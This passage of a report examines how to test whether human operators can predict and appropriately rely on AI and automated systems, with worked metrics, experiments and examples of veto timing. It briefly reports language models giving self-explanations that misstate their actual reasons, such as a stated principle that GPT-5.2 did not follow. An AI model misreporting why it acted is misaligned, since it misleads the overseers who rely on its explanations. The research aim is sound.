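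*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to measure how much an explanation helps, but its baseline is accuracy without the explanation. If an officer scores 84% without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have added 2 of the remaining 16 points, a gain of 12.5%. The officer's gain over always guessing "approve" is still 30%. Readers need to know which baseline a reported gain uses.

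### Formulas from robotics

Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how well people will predict a robot's movements. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A motion is *predictable* if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, so P(trajectory | goal) is high. It is *legible* if someone who does not know the goal can work out the goal early, so P(goal | partial trajectory) is high.

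Their model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. The probability of a trajectory therefore falls exponentially with its cost C, such as its length, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

P(trajectory | goal) ∝ exp(−C(trajectory))

P(goal | partial trajectory) ∝ P(partial trajectory | goal) × P(goal)

For example, suppose a robot's hand starts midway between two cups, both 40 cm ahead, with one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. The hand is reaching for the right-hand cup, and it can either go straight there or first move 10 cm directly to the right and then turn towards the cup. Suppose also that the observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets and thinks each extra 10 cm makes a path ten times less probable.

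| | Straight path | Path that starts sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 50 cm | 54.7 cm |
| Probability if the observer knows the goal, relative to the straight path | 1 | About 1/3 |
| Distance left to the right-hand cup after 10 cm | 40 cm | 44.7 cm |
| Distance left to the left-hand cup after 10 cm | 48.2 cm | 56.6 cm |
| Probability after 10 cm that the goal is the right-hand cup | 87% | 94% |

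Both cups are equally far from the start, so after 10 cm only the remaining distances matter. On the straight path, the left-hand cup is about 8 cm further away than the right-hand one, which makes the right-hand cup 6.6 times as likely to be the target. On the sideways path, the difference is about 12 cm and the right-hand cup is 15 times as likely, so this path is more legible but less predictable.

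The better choice depends on what the person knows. Someone who has just asked for the right-hand cup already knows the goal and may find the sideways movement odd, but a co-worker who did not hear the request may need the early hint to keep out of the way. A tester can check predictability by telling people the goal and asking them to choose the path they expect, and legibility by stopping the movement early and asking them what the goal is. The formulas depend on an assumption about what people expect, so they cannot replace these tests.

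Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, add *explicability*, which is how closely a robot's plan matches the plan that the person expects. With δ for the distance between two plans, one can write it as:

explicability(plan) = −δ(plan, expected plan)

One simple measure of the distance between the two plans is the share of their actions that appear in only one plan. Suppose a person expects a delivery robot to take the corridor, call the lift, ride up and hand over the parcel. If the robot does all this but charges its battery first, the plans share four of five actions and the distance is 0.2. The robot can reduce the distance by choosing a plan closer to the expected one, or by telling the person about its low battery so they expect the stop.

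A plan can be explicable without being predictable. If five routes seem equally sensible to a person, they have only a one in five chance of naming the robot's route beforehand. Asking people afterwards whether the robot's behaviour made sense measures explicability, so a tester who wants to measure predictability has to ask them what the robot will do before it moves.

### Do explanations help people predict?

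Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had all taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or classified people in census data by whether they earned over $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases, predicted the outputs for new ones, studied the same 16 with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for altered cases, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

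Only two improvements were statistically significant. An explanation method called LIME, which estimates how much each feature counted towards an output, raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points. Accuracy in counterfactual tests rose by about 10 points with explanations that showed the most similar example the network had learned. Both estimates are uncertain by about 9 points either way. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance.

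An explanation of a past output may not help people predict the next one. In one case, a network rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and one explanation method identified that word as a sufficient condition for the rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict that the output would become negative.

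The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Their ratings did not reliably indicate whether they would predict correctly. The method that combined several kinds of explanation was among the best rated but had no clear effect on the students' accuracy. Asking operators whether they find explanations helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can predict the machine.

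*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four larger experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up amounts for features such as bathrooms and floor area. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw the amounts. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions.

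People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what their model would predict, while people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were worse at it than those who saw no workings. But being better at predicting the two-feature model did not lead people to follow it more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden workings, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

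The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this error less than people who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. This suggests that the workings had distracted people from the apartment.

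Predicting what a machine will output is different from predicting whether the output will be right. Someone could work out exactly how much the model would add for three bathrooms and still not notice that the total was absurd. An operator who has to catch errors should be tested on both kinds of prediction.

### Predicting language models

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested whether people can tell when a language model will be right. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements and used them to train a small language model, BERT, to imitate how people's expectations change. They then compared the simulated expectations with the performance of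 eight larger models.

When the scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1, while the others scored between 0.47 and 0.53. When the scoring suited a cautious user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last. But all eight models then scored between 0.38 and 0.39, and they are now old, so this is only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to predict when errors have serious consequences.

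A more capable model could make more mistakes in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user may correctly give the first model only arithmetic but assume that the second can do all three. If the user asks the second model equal numbers of each kind of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model gets everything right.

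Language models can also explain their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's answers to related questions. Twenty-eight participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. For instance, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, closing about 5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

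In Hong and Roth's study, explanations led to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and accuracy fell for one type of altered question. Their conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions is therefore too strong. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an operator who feels much surer but predicts hardly any better may stop checking the machine.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. With explanations, a weaker model improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, far more than people did. On the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. So a study that uses models as predictors is weak evidence about whether explanations would help people.

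This limits what we can conclude from Mayne and colleagues, who had five language models predict the answers of 18 models (some models were in both groups). The questions included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee would resign, and the altered versions were similar cases from real datasets. Explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the available gain. No predictor could have achieved the full gain, because a model sometimes gives different answers when asked the same question again. For Qwen3-32B, explanations provided 36% of the gain, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 78%.

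But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on that principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

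In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) focused on unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Another language model read transcripts of such behaviour and predicted whether a given edit would change it. Tools that read the first model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident claims that were often wrong.

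These results are less encouraging than those of Mayne and colleagues, probably in part because the cases were harder. A stated reason such as a patient's age applies to many similar patients, but few people would think to ask whether a parameter's name had caused an error. Correct predictions also matter most to an operator when the machine behaves unexpectedly.

### When a good score misleads

People may improve on a test just from practice. Hase and Bansal credit the explanations with any improvement between their two rounds, since nothing else about the test changed. But by the second round, the students had also seen the cases and had more time to think about them. A tester can check for this by having a second group repeat the test without explanations. If both groups improve by 5 points, the explanations have probably added nothing.

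Easy questions can make operators look better at predicting a machine than they are, and make explanations look useless. When Hong and Roth changed only words such as "some" or "all" in a question, people predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers without an explanation, often by assuming that it would repeat its previous answer. When the changed question overturned an assumption in the original, they predicted only 36%. A tester could get a score near either figure just by choosing the questions. It is better to draw most cases from the operator's own work and to report easy and hard ones separately.

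The most dangerous mistake is to test only ordinary cases. If a machine behaves normally in 98 of 100 situations, an operator who predicts 95% of the normal situations but only 20% of the failures will still score 93.5% overall. A random sample of 50 situations would contain about one failure, so we would learn almost nothing about how well the operator predicts failures, where a wrong prediction matters most. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise scored people's guesses about the model only on ten typical apartments, so we do not know how well people would have predicted it on unusual ones.

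The tester has to add failures to the test, for example from incident reports, known mode changes and simulated sensor faults. Some should be failures the operator has not seen in training, because otherwise the operator may score well from memory alone. The tester should score predictions of failures separately from predictions of normal operation.

The prediction must also come early enough to be useful. The crew of flight 214 realised that their airplane was too slow only at about 200 feet. In a simulator, the tester can stop the same scenario at different points for different crews to find out how far ahead they can predict the problem. If most crews recognise it 5 seconds before the last chance to recover but need 10 seconds to act, they have failed the test, however accurate their answers are.

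## Testing whether people rely on the machine appropriately

A person who can predict a machine's errors may still accept them, because checking takes time or the wrong answer looks convincing. Reliance therefore needs a separate test in which the machine's advice is sometimes wrong. Counting what people accept and reject is easy, but some common summaries of the counts hide the most serious errors.

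### What trust should rest on

Much of this research builds on a theory from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this theory, a person's beliefs about the machine shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it. They then act on that intention unless something prevents them, such as a lack of time. Understanding a machine therefore affects reliance only by changing what a person believes about it.

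The beliefs concern three things:

- Performance: what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- Process: how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

A physician might trust a diagnostic program because it was right about her last 200 patients, because she knows how it weighs test results, or because its makers designed it for patients like hers. People also infer one of these reasons from another, such as when they take a good record as a sign of a sound method. Lee and See argue that trust is fairly stable when it has several of these bases but can collapse quickly when it has only one.

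Trust should also match what the machine can do. It can be at the right level overall (good *calibration*) but hardly change when the machine gets much better or worse (poor *resolution*). Trust lacks *specificity* when people trust the machine equally across its functions, modes or circumstances. The pilot of flight 214 had good reason to trust the 777's autothrottle in most modes, but he also trusted it in HOLD.

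Asking people how much they trust a machine is a poor substitute for observing how much they rely on it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites a meta-analysis in which more reliable automation raised trust about twice as much as it raised reliance.

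### When understanding adds to the track record

Suppose a program is right 90% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If the user cannot tell which of the program's answers are wrong, the best strategy is to accept them all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make this point about random errors, which have no pattern a person could recognise. When errors are random, the user only needs to know the program's track record, and learning how the program works would not improve the user's decisions.

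Understanding how a machine works can help people decide when to rely on it if its errors are systematic. If a physician knows that a diagnostic program doesn't account for medication, she can reject its advice for patients whose drugs distort the test results and accept it for the rest. She couldn't identify those patients from the program's 90% record alone. Understanding the process can also help where the record no longer applies, for example after an update or with a new kind of patient.

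Short ran two experiments in which participants decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if more than 6 inches of snow would fall. They saw an automated forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time, and some also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, with 208 people, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict. In the second, with 163, the algorithm sometimes miscalculated, so the raw data could expose the error. People trusted the more reliable forecast more, relied on it more and made better decisions with it. The raw data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable, but Short describes this only as a trend. People also tended to rely on the highly reliable forecast less than its track record justified.

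*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes a stricter view of explanations, arguing that a perfectly rational person who has all the information about a case, plus the machine's advice, gains nothing from an explanation of that advice because it only repackages what they already have. Unlike this ideal person, real operators overlook things and don't know how often the machine is right in every kind of case. An explanation can help them by pointing to something they missed or by indicating when the machine tends to fail.

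### Counting acceptances and rejections

In an invented example, a person makes 100 decisions between two options with the help of a program that is right on 75 of them. She does this once without explanations and once with them, on similar cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, of 75 | 70 | 73 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 25 | 15 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
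| Hit rate | 93% | 97% |
| Correct rejection rate | 40% | 28% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Bias (c) | −0.88 | −1.26 |

With the explanations, the user accepted three more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones. These changes cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanations made no difference.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell correct advice from wrong advice (*sensitivity*) from how inclined the person is to accept advice of either kind (*bias*). With H for the hit rate, F for the share of wrong advice accepted, and z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve:

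d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Without explanations, H is 0.93 and F is 0.60, so d′ = 1.50 − 0.25 = 1.25 and c = −(1.50 + 0.25)/2 = −0.88. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell correct from wrong advice at all. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice.

Some bias toward accepting the advice is sensible because most of it is correct. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best value of c is ln(25/75)/d′. Without explanations this is −0.88, which was her actual value. With explanations the best value is about −0.81, but hers was −1.26. She seems to have become slightly better at judging the advice but much too willing to accept it.

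The 0.1 improvement in d′ may be due to chance. For one person and 100 decisions, its standard error is about 0.35 to 0.4. A tester needs many more decisions, usually from many people, to detect a change that small.

The equal accuracy also depends on how often the program is right. If the person kept the same hit and correct rejection rates with a program that was right 95% of the time, her accuracy would be 91% without explanations and 94% with them. If the program was right only half the time, the figures would be 67% and 63%. People's rates would probably change with the program's reliability, but a tester can still make explanations look good or bad by choosing how much of the advice is wrong. It is safer to report both rates and weigh them by how much harm each kind of error does in the job.

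### Influence and agreement

Someone who accepts wrong advice may have changed her mind because of it, or may have been about to make the same mistake. To separate these cases, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates, using only the cases where the person and the program disagree:

relative AI reliance = changes to the correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct

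relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the first answer was correct and the advice wrong

Suppose the person in the example, deciding by herself, would have been right on 60 of the 75 decisions where the advice was correct and 12 of the 25 where it was wrong, for a total of 72. Suppose also that she never changes an answer when the program agrees with it. Without explanations, her relative AI reliance is 10/15 (67%) and her relative self-reliance is 10/12 (83%). With explanations, they are 13/15 (87%) and 7/12 (58%).

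Her correct rejection rate of 40% made her look more gullible than she was. Of the 15 wrong recommendations she accepted without explanations, 13 matched mistakes she had already made, so the program misled her only twice. With explanations, it misled her five times.

The shared mistakes still matter, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if the physician reached it first. Agreement may also make these mistakes harder to catch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A tester should therefore report the two relative rates alongside the ordinary hit and correct rejection rates.

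Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the program together do better than either would alone. The person in the example meets this standard both with and without explanations, since she and the program score 80% together, compared with 72% for her alone and 75% for the program alone. The standard therefore does not reveal the large drop in her self-reliance.

Guo and colleagues instead measure what people lose by relying too much or too little, and what they lose by relying in the wrong cases. They start from the *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the program. In the example, the program is right in 15 of the 27 disagreements. A perfect judge would follow it in exactly those 15 and get 87 decisions right, missing only the 13 where she and the program made the same mistake. Always following the program would get 75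 right, so a perfect judge would gain 12 correct decisions by combining her answers with the program's.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she followed the program, of 27 | 12 | 18 |
| Correct decisions by a perfect judge | 87 | 87 |
| Best possible at her reliance level | 84 | 84 |
| Her correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | (87 − 84)/12 = 25% | (87 − 84)/12 = 25% |
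| Discrimination loss | (84 − 80)/12 = 33% | (84 − 80)/12 = 33% |

She relied on the program too little without explanations and too much with them, and the resulting loss was the same. Her discrimination loss did not change either, which casts more doubt on the small rise in d′. The perfect judge is a higher standard than anyone could reach, because in many cases nobody could know who was right. Guo and colleagues use a similar upper limit in their analyses and check it against a more cautious estimate.

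Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted how often people accepted correct and wrong advice, without separating cases where the advice influenced them from cases where they already agreed with it. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the other two used a scheme that classifies the machine's influence as beneficial or harmful. Rates of "overreliance" from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same denominator.

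### Experiments with explained advice

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much better than the people it advised. In one experiment, people identified fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI, which scored 87% by itself. Anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their accuracy, even if it made them less critical.

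Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, explanations of the two most likely answers, or one explanation with a second added only when the AI was less confident. The explanations for reviews highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. One of the researchers wrote short arguments to explain the answers to the logic questions.

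People with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed only its confidence and 88% when it explained its recommended answer. These explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily recognise the AI's mistakes on book reviews.

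Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions and found that people relied on the AI somewhat more than they should have, but that this explained very little of the loss. People lost far more by accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Making people more sceptical in general would have addressed only the smaller loss.

Schemmer and colleagues got a better result with hotel reviews, in an experiment with 200 people. Each judged whether 16 reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from a program. Half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the program. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not a statistically significant change. They conclude that explanations reduced disuse without simply making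 people accept more advice.

The same figures also show that people could barely tell when the program was right. Without explanations, they switched to its answer in 30% of disagreements when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they were cautious but hardly better than chance at choosing when to switch. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, a small sign that people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect on relative AI reliance was only just significant, and people with explanations were still only 56% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%.

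Other experiments have found effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies. In one of them, from 2021, Buçinca and others found that showing people which features had influenced the AI led them to accept more wrong advice. Two of the five found that this kind of explanation improved reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that had examples than with those that showed only influential features. However, relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise. For example, the drop in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

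Summaries of the evidence can also seem to conflict when they compare different things. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between decisions made with explained and unexplained AI advice. Short cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others as evidence that explanations improve performance. Both can be true if the improvement is over working without AI. A buyer choosing between a version of a program that explains its advice and one that doesn't needs the comparison with unexplained advice.

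### Written explanations and feedback on trust

Language models can produce fluent explanations for almost any answer, so it is more important to know whether people can recognize a bad one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split the recommendation up by input. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference, and there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct from wrong advice. The gain seems to have come mostly from people agreeing with the AI more often.

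*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI with whether they followed its advice. People who reported more reliance followed the advice more often, but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the explanations tended to report more reliance, and those who used the underlying evidence less. These are correlations, so looking at the evidence may make people more critical, or critical people may be more likely to look at it.

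*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether a program could help people by telling them when they trust a machine too much or too little. It used the kind of vehicle task used in the display experiments. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, feedback instructed the participant to take time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make participants' reliance more accurate. A more transparent display did, and it also sped up decisions and reduced workload. The feedback did not add to these benefits.

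*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce disuse without an equal rise in misuse. This makes sense if explanations mainly increase acceptance, because they would then be shown to people who accept too little. But low trust is sometimes justified, such as when the machine has started to fail, and persuasive explanations would then do harm.

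Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results across their 22 experiments. Seven showed positive effects on appropriate reliance, five showed negative effects and six showed no clear effect. Explanations based on influential features or examples generally made no difference. The more successful interventions included a second opinion, explanations that set out a deduction, and *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task to make people think before they accept advice. For instance, the program may withhold its recommendation until the person has answered.

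### Why the results are mixed

Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. These reasons imply different results, so researchers can test them against each other.

| Why explanations often fail | What should reduce misuse | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| People do not check, and take an explanation as a sign of competence | Making people think before they accept | The content of the explanation, if it sounds plausible |
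| Checking costs more than it is worth | Higher stakes, or explanations that make checking quicker | Reminders that leave the costs and benefits unchanged |
| The explanation does not help people verify the answer | Information that exposes an error | More effort spent studying the same explanation |

There is good evidence that many people don't check the AI's reasoning. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, 42% of those whose answers they analysed mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check its reasoning. Another 9% said they had used the highlights to read faster. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations increased agreement with correct and wrong advice about equally, as one would expect if people took the explanations as a sign of competence. The benefits of cognitive forcing also suggest that many people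 don't check.

But people check advice more when they have more to gain, so they are not simply inattentive. In the five studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected how often people accepted wrong advice. Vasconcelos concludes that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. Participants in Loft and colleagues' experiment also checked advice more often when more money was at stake.

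The effort of checking cannot explain everything either. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy that nobody could earn on the reviews by blindly following the AI, and explanations still did not help. Fok and Weld offer the third reason in the table, that an explanation is useful only so far as it lets people verify the answer. People can check a route through a maze by following it to the exit. But the highlighted words in a hotel review show only what influenced the program, so even a careful reader could not learn from them whether the reviewer had stayed at the hotel. The trust feedback experiment also supports this account, because people did better when given more information about the advice but not when told to check more carefully.

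Verifiability alone does not ensure appropriate reliance, though. The 131 students in the vehicle task could have used the high display to find every error, yet it hardly helped them reject wrong advice. Comparing the display with the map may have taken too much effort in the time they had, or they may not have tried. Most plausibly, verifiability limits how much an explanation can help, while effort and attention determine how much of that help people get. This would explain why explanations worked in mazes but not on reviews.

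A direct test would vary whether people can verify the explanations and how much they are paid for correct answers. If higher pay reduced misuse only when the explanations were verifiable, both verifiability and the incentive to check would matter. If higher pay reduced misuse equally with both kinds of explanation, people were probably ignoring the explanations and working out the answer themselves. Adding a group that had to answer before seeing the advice would show how much of the remaining misuse came from not thinking at all.

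### Planning a reliance test

Most of the evidence comes from people who don't do the job in question. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people and seven used a simulated AI. A hospital should test its own physicians with the actual program. The test should include a group that sees the advice without explanations, and another that sees only the advice and the program's confidence, since a confidence figure is often easier to provide than an explanation.

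Asking people for an initial answer lets the tester see whether the advice changed their minds or they already agreed with it. But it is also a form of cognitive forcing, and may make people more careful than they will be at work. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, in which people who answered before seeing the advice were not clearly more accurate than people who saw it immediately. That is reassuring, but operators under time pressure may behave differently. If operators will see the advice immediately on the job, at least one test group should too.

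The test also needs enough wrong recommendations. If people reject 40% of 25 wrong recommendations, the measured rate is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. With 100, the uncertainty is still about 10 points. If the program is right 95% of the time, a realistic test with 100 wrong recommendations requires 2,000 decisions, for example 50 each from 40 operators. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

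A tester can save time by including more errors than the program would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a program with 86% accuracy but chose reviews so that half its advice was wrong. However, operators who notice that a program is often wrong may become more suspicious than they would be on the job, and so reject more of the wrong advice than they normally would. To check for this, the tester can also run a short test at the realistic error rate and see whether operators accept advice about as readily in both.

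The results of the prediction test help in choosing a remedy. Operators who did not foresee the errors they accepted may need training, or information that makes such errors visible. Further explanations are unlikely to help operators who foresaw the errors but accepted them anyway. These operators may need more time to check the machine's advice, or a job in which rejecting it does not create extra work for them.

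## Setting human control to match what people can understand

Operators who do well on tests of prediction and reliance may still have little control over a machine on the job because they lack the time or the means to act on what they know. A level of automation describes only what an operator is allowed to do, so a rater also has to check whether the operator can do it in the time available.

### A veto that comes too late

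Suppose a program in the control room of a gas network proposes closing a valve, then closes it after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it. The operator needs 12 seconds to read the proposal and another 15 to check it against the pressure readings, so the valve closes 7 seconds before they can make an informed veto. The program is still at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and level 3 on Simmler and Frischknecht's, because the operator can veto its action.

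The operator can still press the stop button in time, but after reading the proposal she has 8 seconds left, enough for about half of the check. If she stops everything she hasn't finished checking, the program will never close a valve. If she stops only the proposals that look odd at first sight, the program makes most of the decisions.

An informed veto is possible only if:

time to notice + time to read + time to check + time to stop the machine ≤ time before the machine acts

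The example ignores the time she needs to notice the proposal and press the button, so the real shortfall would be more than 7 seconds. A designer could try several remedies:

| Change | Time needed | Time allowed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 seconds | 20 seconds | −7 seconds |
| Lengthen the countdown | 27 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Show the relevant readings beside the proposal, which cuts the check to 6 seconds | 18 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
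| Make the program wait for approval | 27 seconds | No limit | Not applicable |

A margin of 2 or 3 seconds is too small, because the time a person needs varies from one proposal to the next. If an operator's checking time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 27 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, she would finish within a 30-second countdown only 73% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, she would need about 35 seconds. Proposals may also overlap. If a second one arrives 10 seconds after the first, she will finish checking it 54 seconds after the first appeared, but its countdown will have ended at 40 seconds. The rater should therefore time operators during a busy hour.

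If the program waits for approval, a slow operator delays the valve's closing instead of letting it close unchecked. This is safer only if the delay is safe, which it may not be if gas is leaking. Approval can also become a habit. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to United Nations talks on weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. A low correct rejection rate can reveal this habit. An operator who approves nearly all of the wrong proposals has little influence on the outcome, even though the machine cannot act without her.

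Some machines have to act faster than any person could check. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming threats. Once someone switches them on, they find, track and fire at anything that fits a preset profile, such as a range of speeds and angles of approach. They use no AI. People supervise them and can disable them, but a friendly aircraft that fits the profile is still in danger. The crew makes its most useful decisions before any target appears, when it sets the profile and chooses when to switch the gun on. A rater should describe that earlier control and give little credit for a veto the crew could rarely use.

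### What prediction and understanding each contribute

To set a profile sensibly, the crew has to predict what the gun will do with it. They may also want to understand why. Holland Michel (2020) calls these two requirements predictability and understandability, and examines them for military AI in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

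People can also understand how a military machine works without being able to predict what it will do. A loitering munition such as the Harpy flies a search pattern over an area and dives into a target of a given class, for example an enemy radar. This rule is easy to explain. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. For the Harpy, this uncertainty comes mostly from the surroundings, since the operator cannot know which radars will be switched on.

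The opposite case might be a neural network that sorts photographs of vehicles. After a few months, an analyst may know that it mistakes buses for lorries at dusk, though neither the analyst nor the programmers can say why.

A commander who can predict a weapon's effects can decide whether to use it. Understanding helps when conditions change. If the analyst knew that the network relied on the colour of the roof, she could work out before winter that it would also fail after snow. Understanding also helps people correct a fault.

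"Predictable" can describe a machine's individual actions or their overall result. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* discusses a swarm of drones that coordinate with each other. Nobody can fully predict what each drone will do, but the drones' flexibility can make the swarm more reliable in achieving its objective. A commander who cares only about the objective may find the swarm predictable enough, but people who live under its flight path need to know what the individual drones will do. A predictability rating should therefore cover whatever could cause the harm.

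UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for Holland Michel's report, says it is unclear how anyone could measure or enforce the right thresholds. Testing people's predictions solves part of the measurement problem if the threshold specifies who must predict, in which situations and how far ahead. For example, a navy might require trained crews to predict correctly, in 95 of 100 simulated cases, whether the gun would fire on an approaching aircraft. Choosing 95 would still be a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

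### Four combinations and what to do about them

A machine can be predictable, understandable, both or neither for a given operator. Each combination calls for a different response.

| Operator can predict it | Operator can understand it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep the machine's authority, within the conditions in which tests gave these results |
| Yes | No | Test more, especially in unusual conditions |
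| No | Yes | Narrow the operating conditions, or improve the display |
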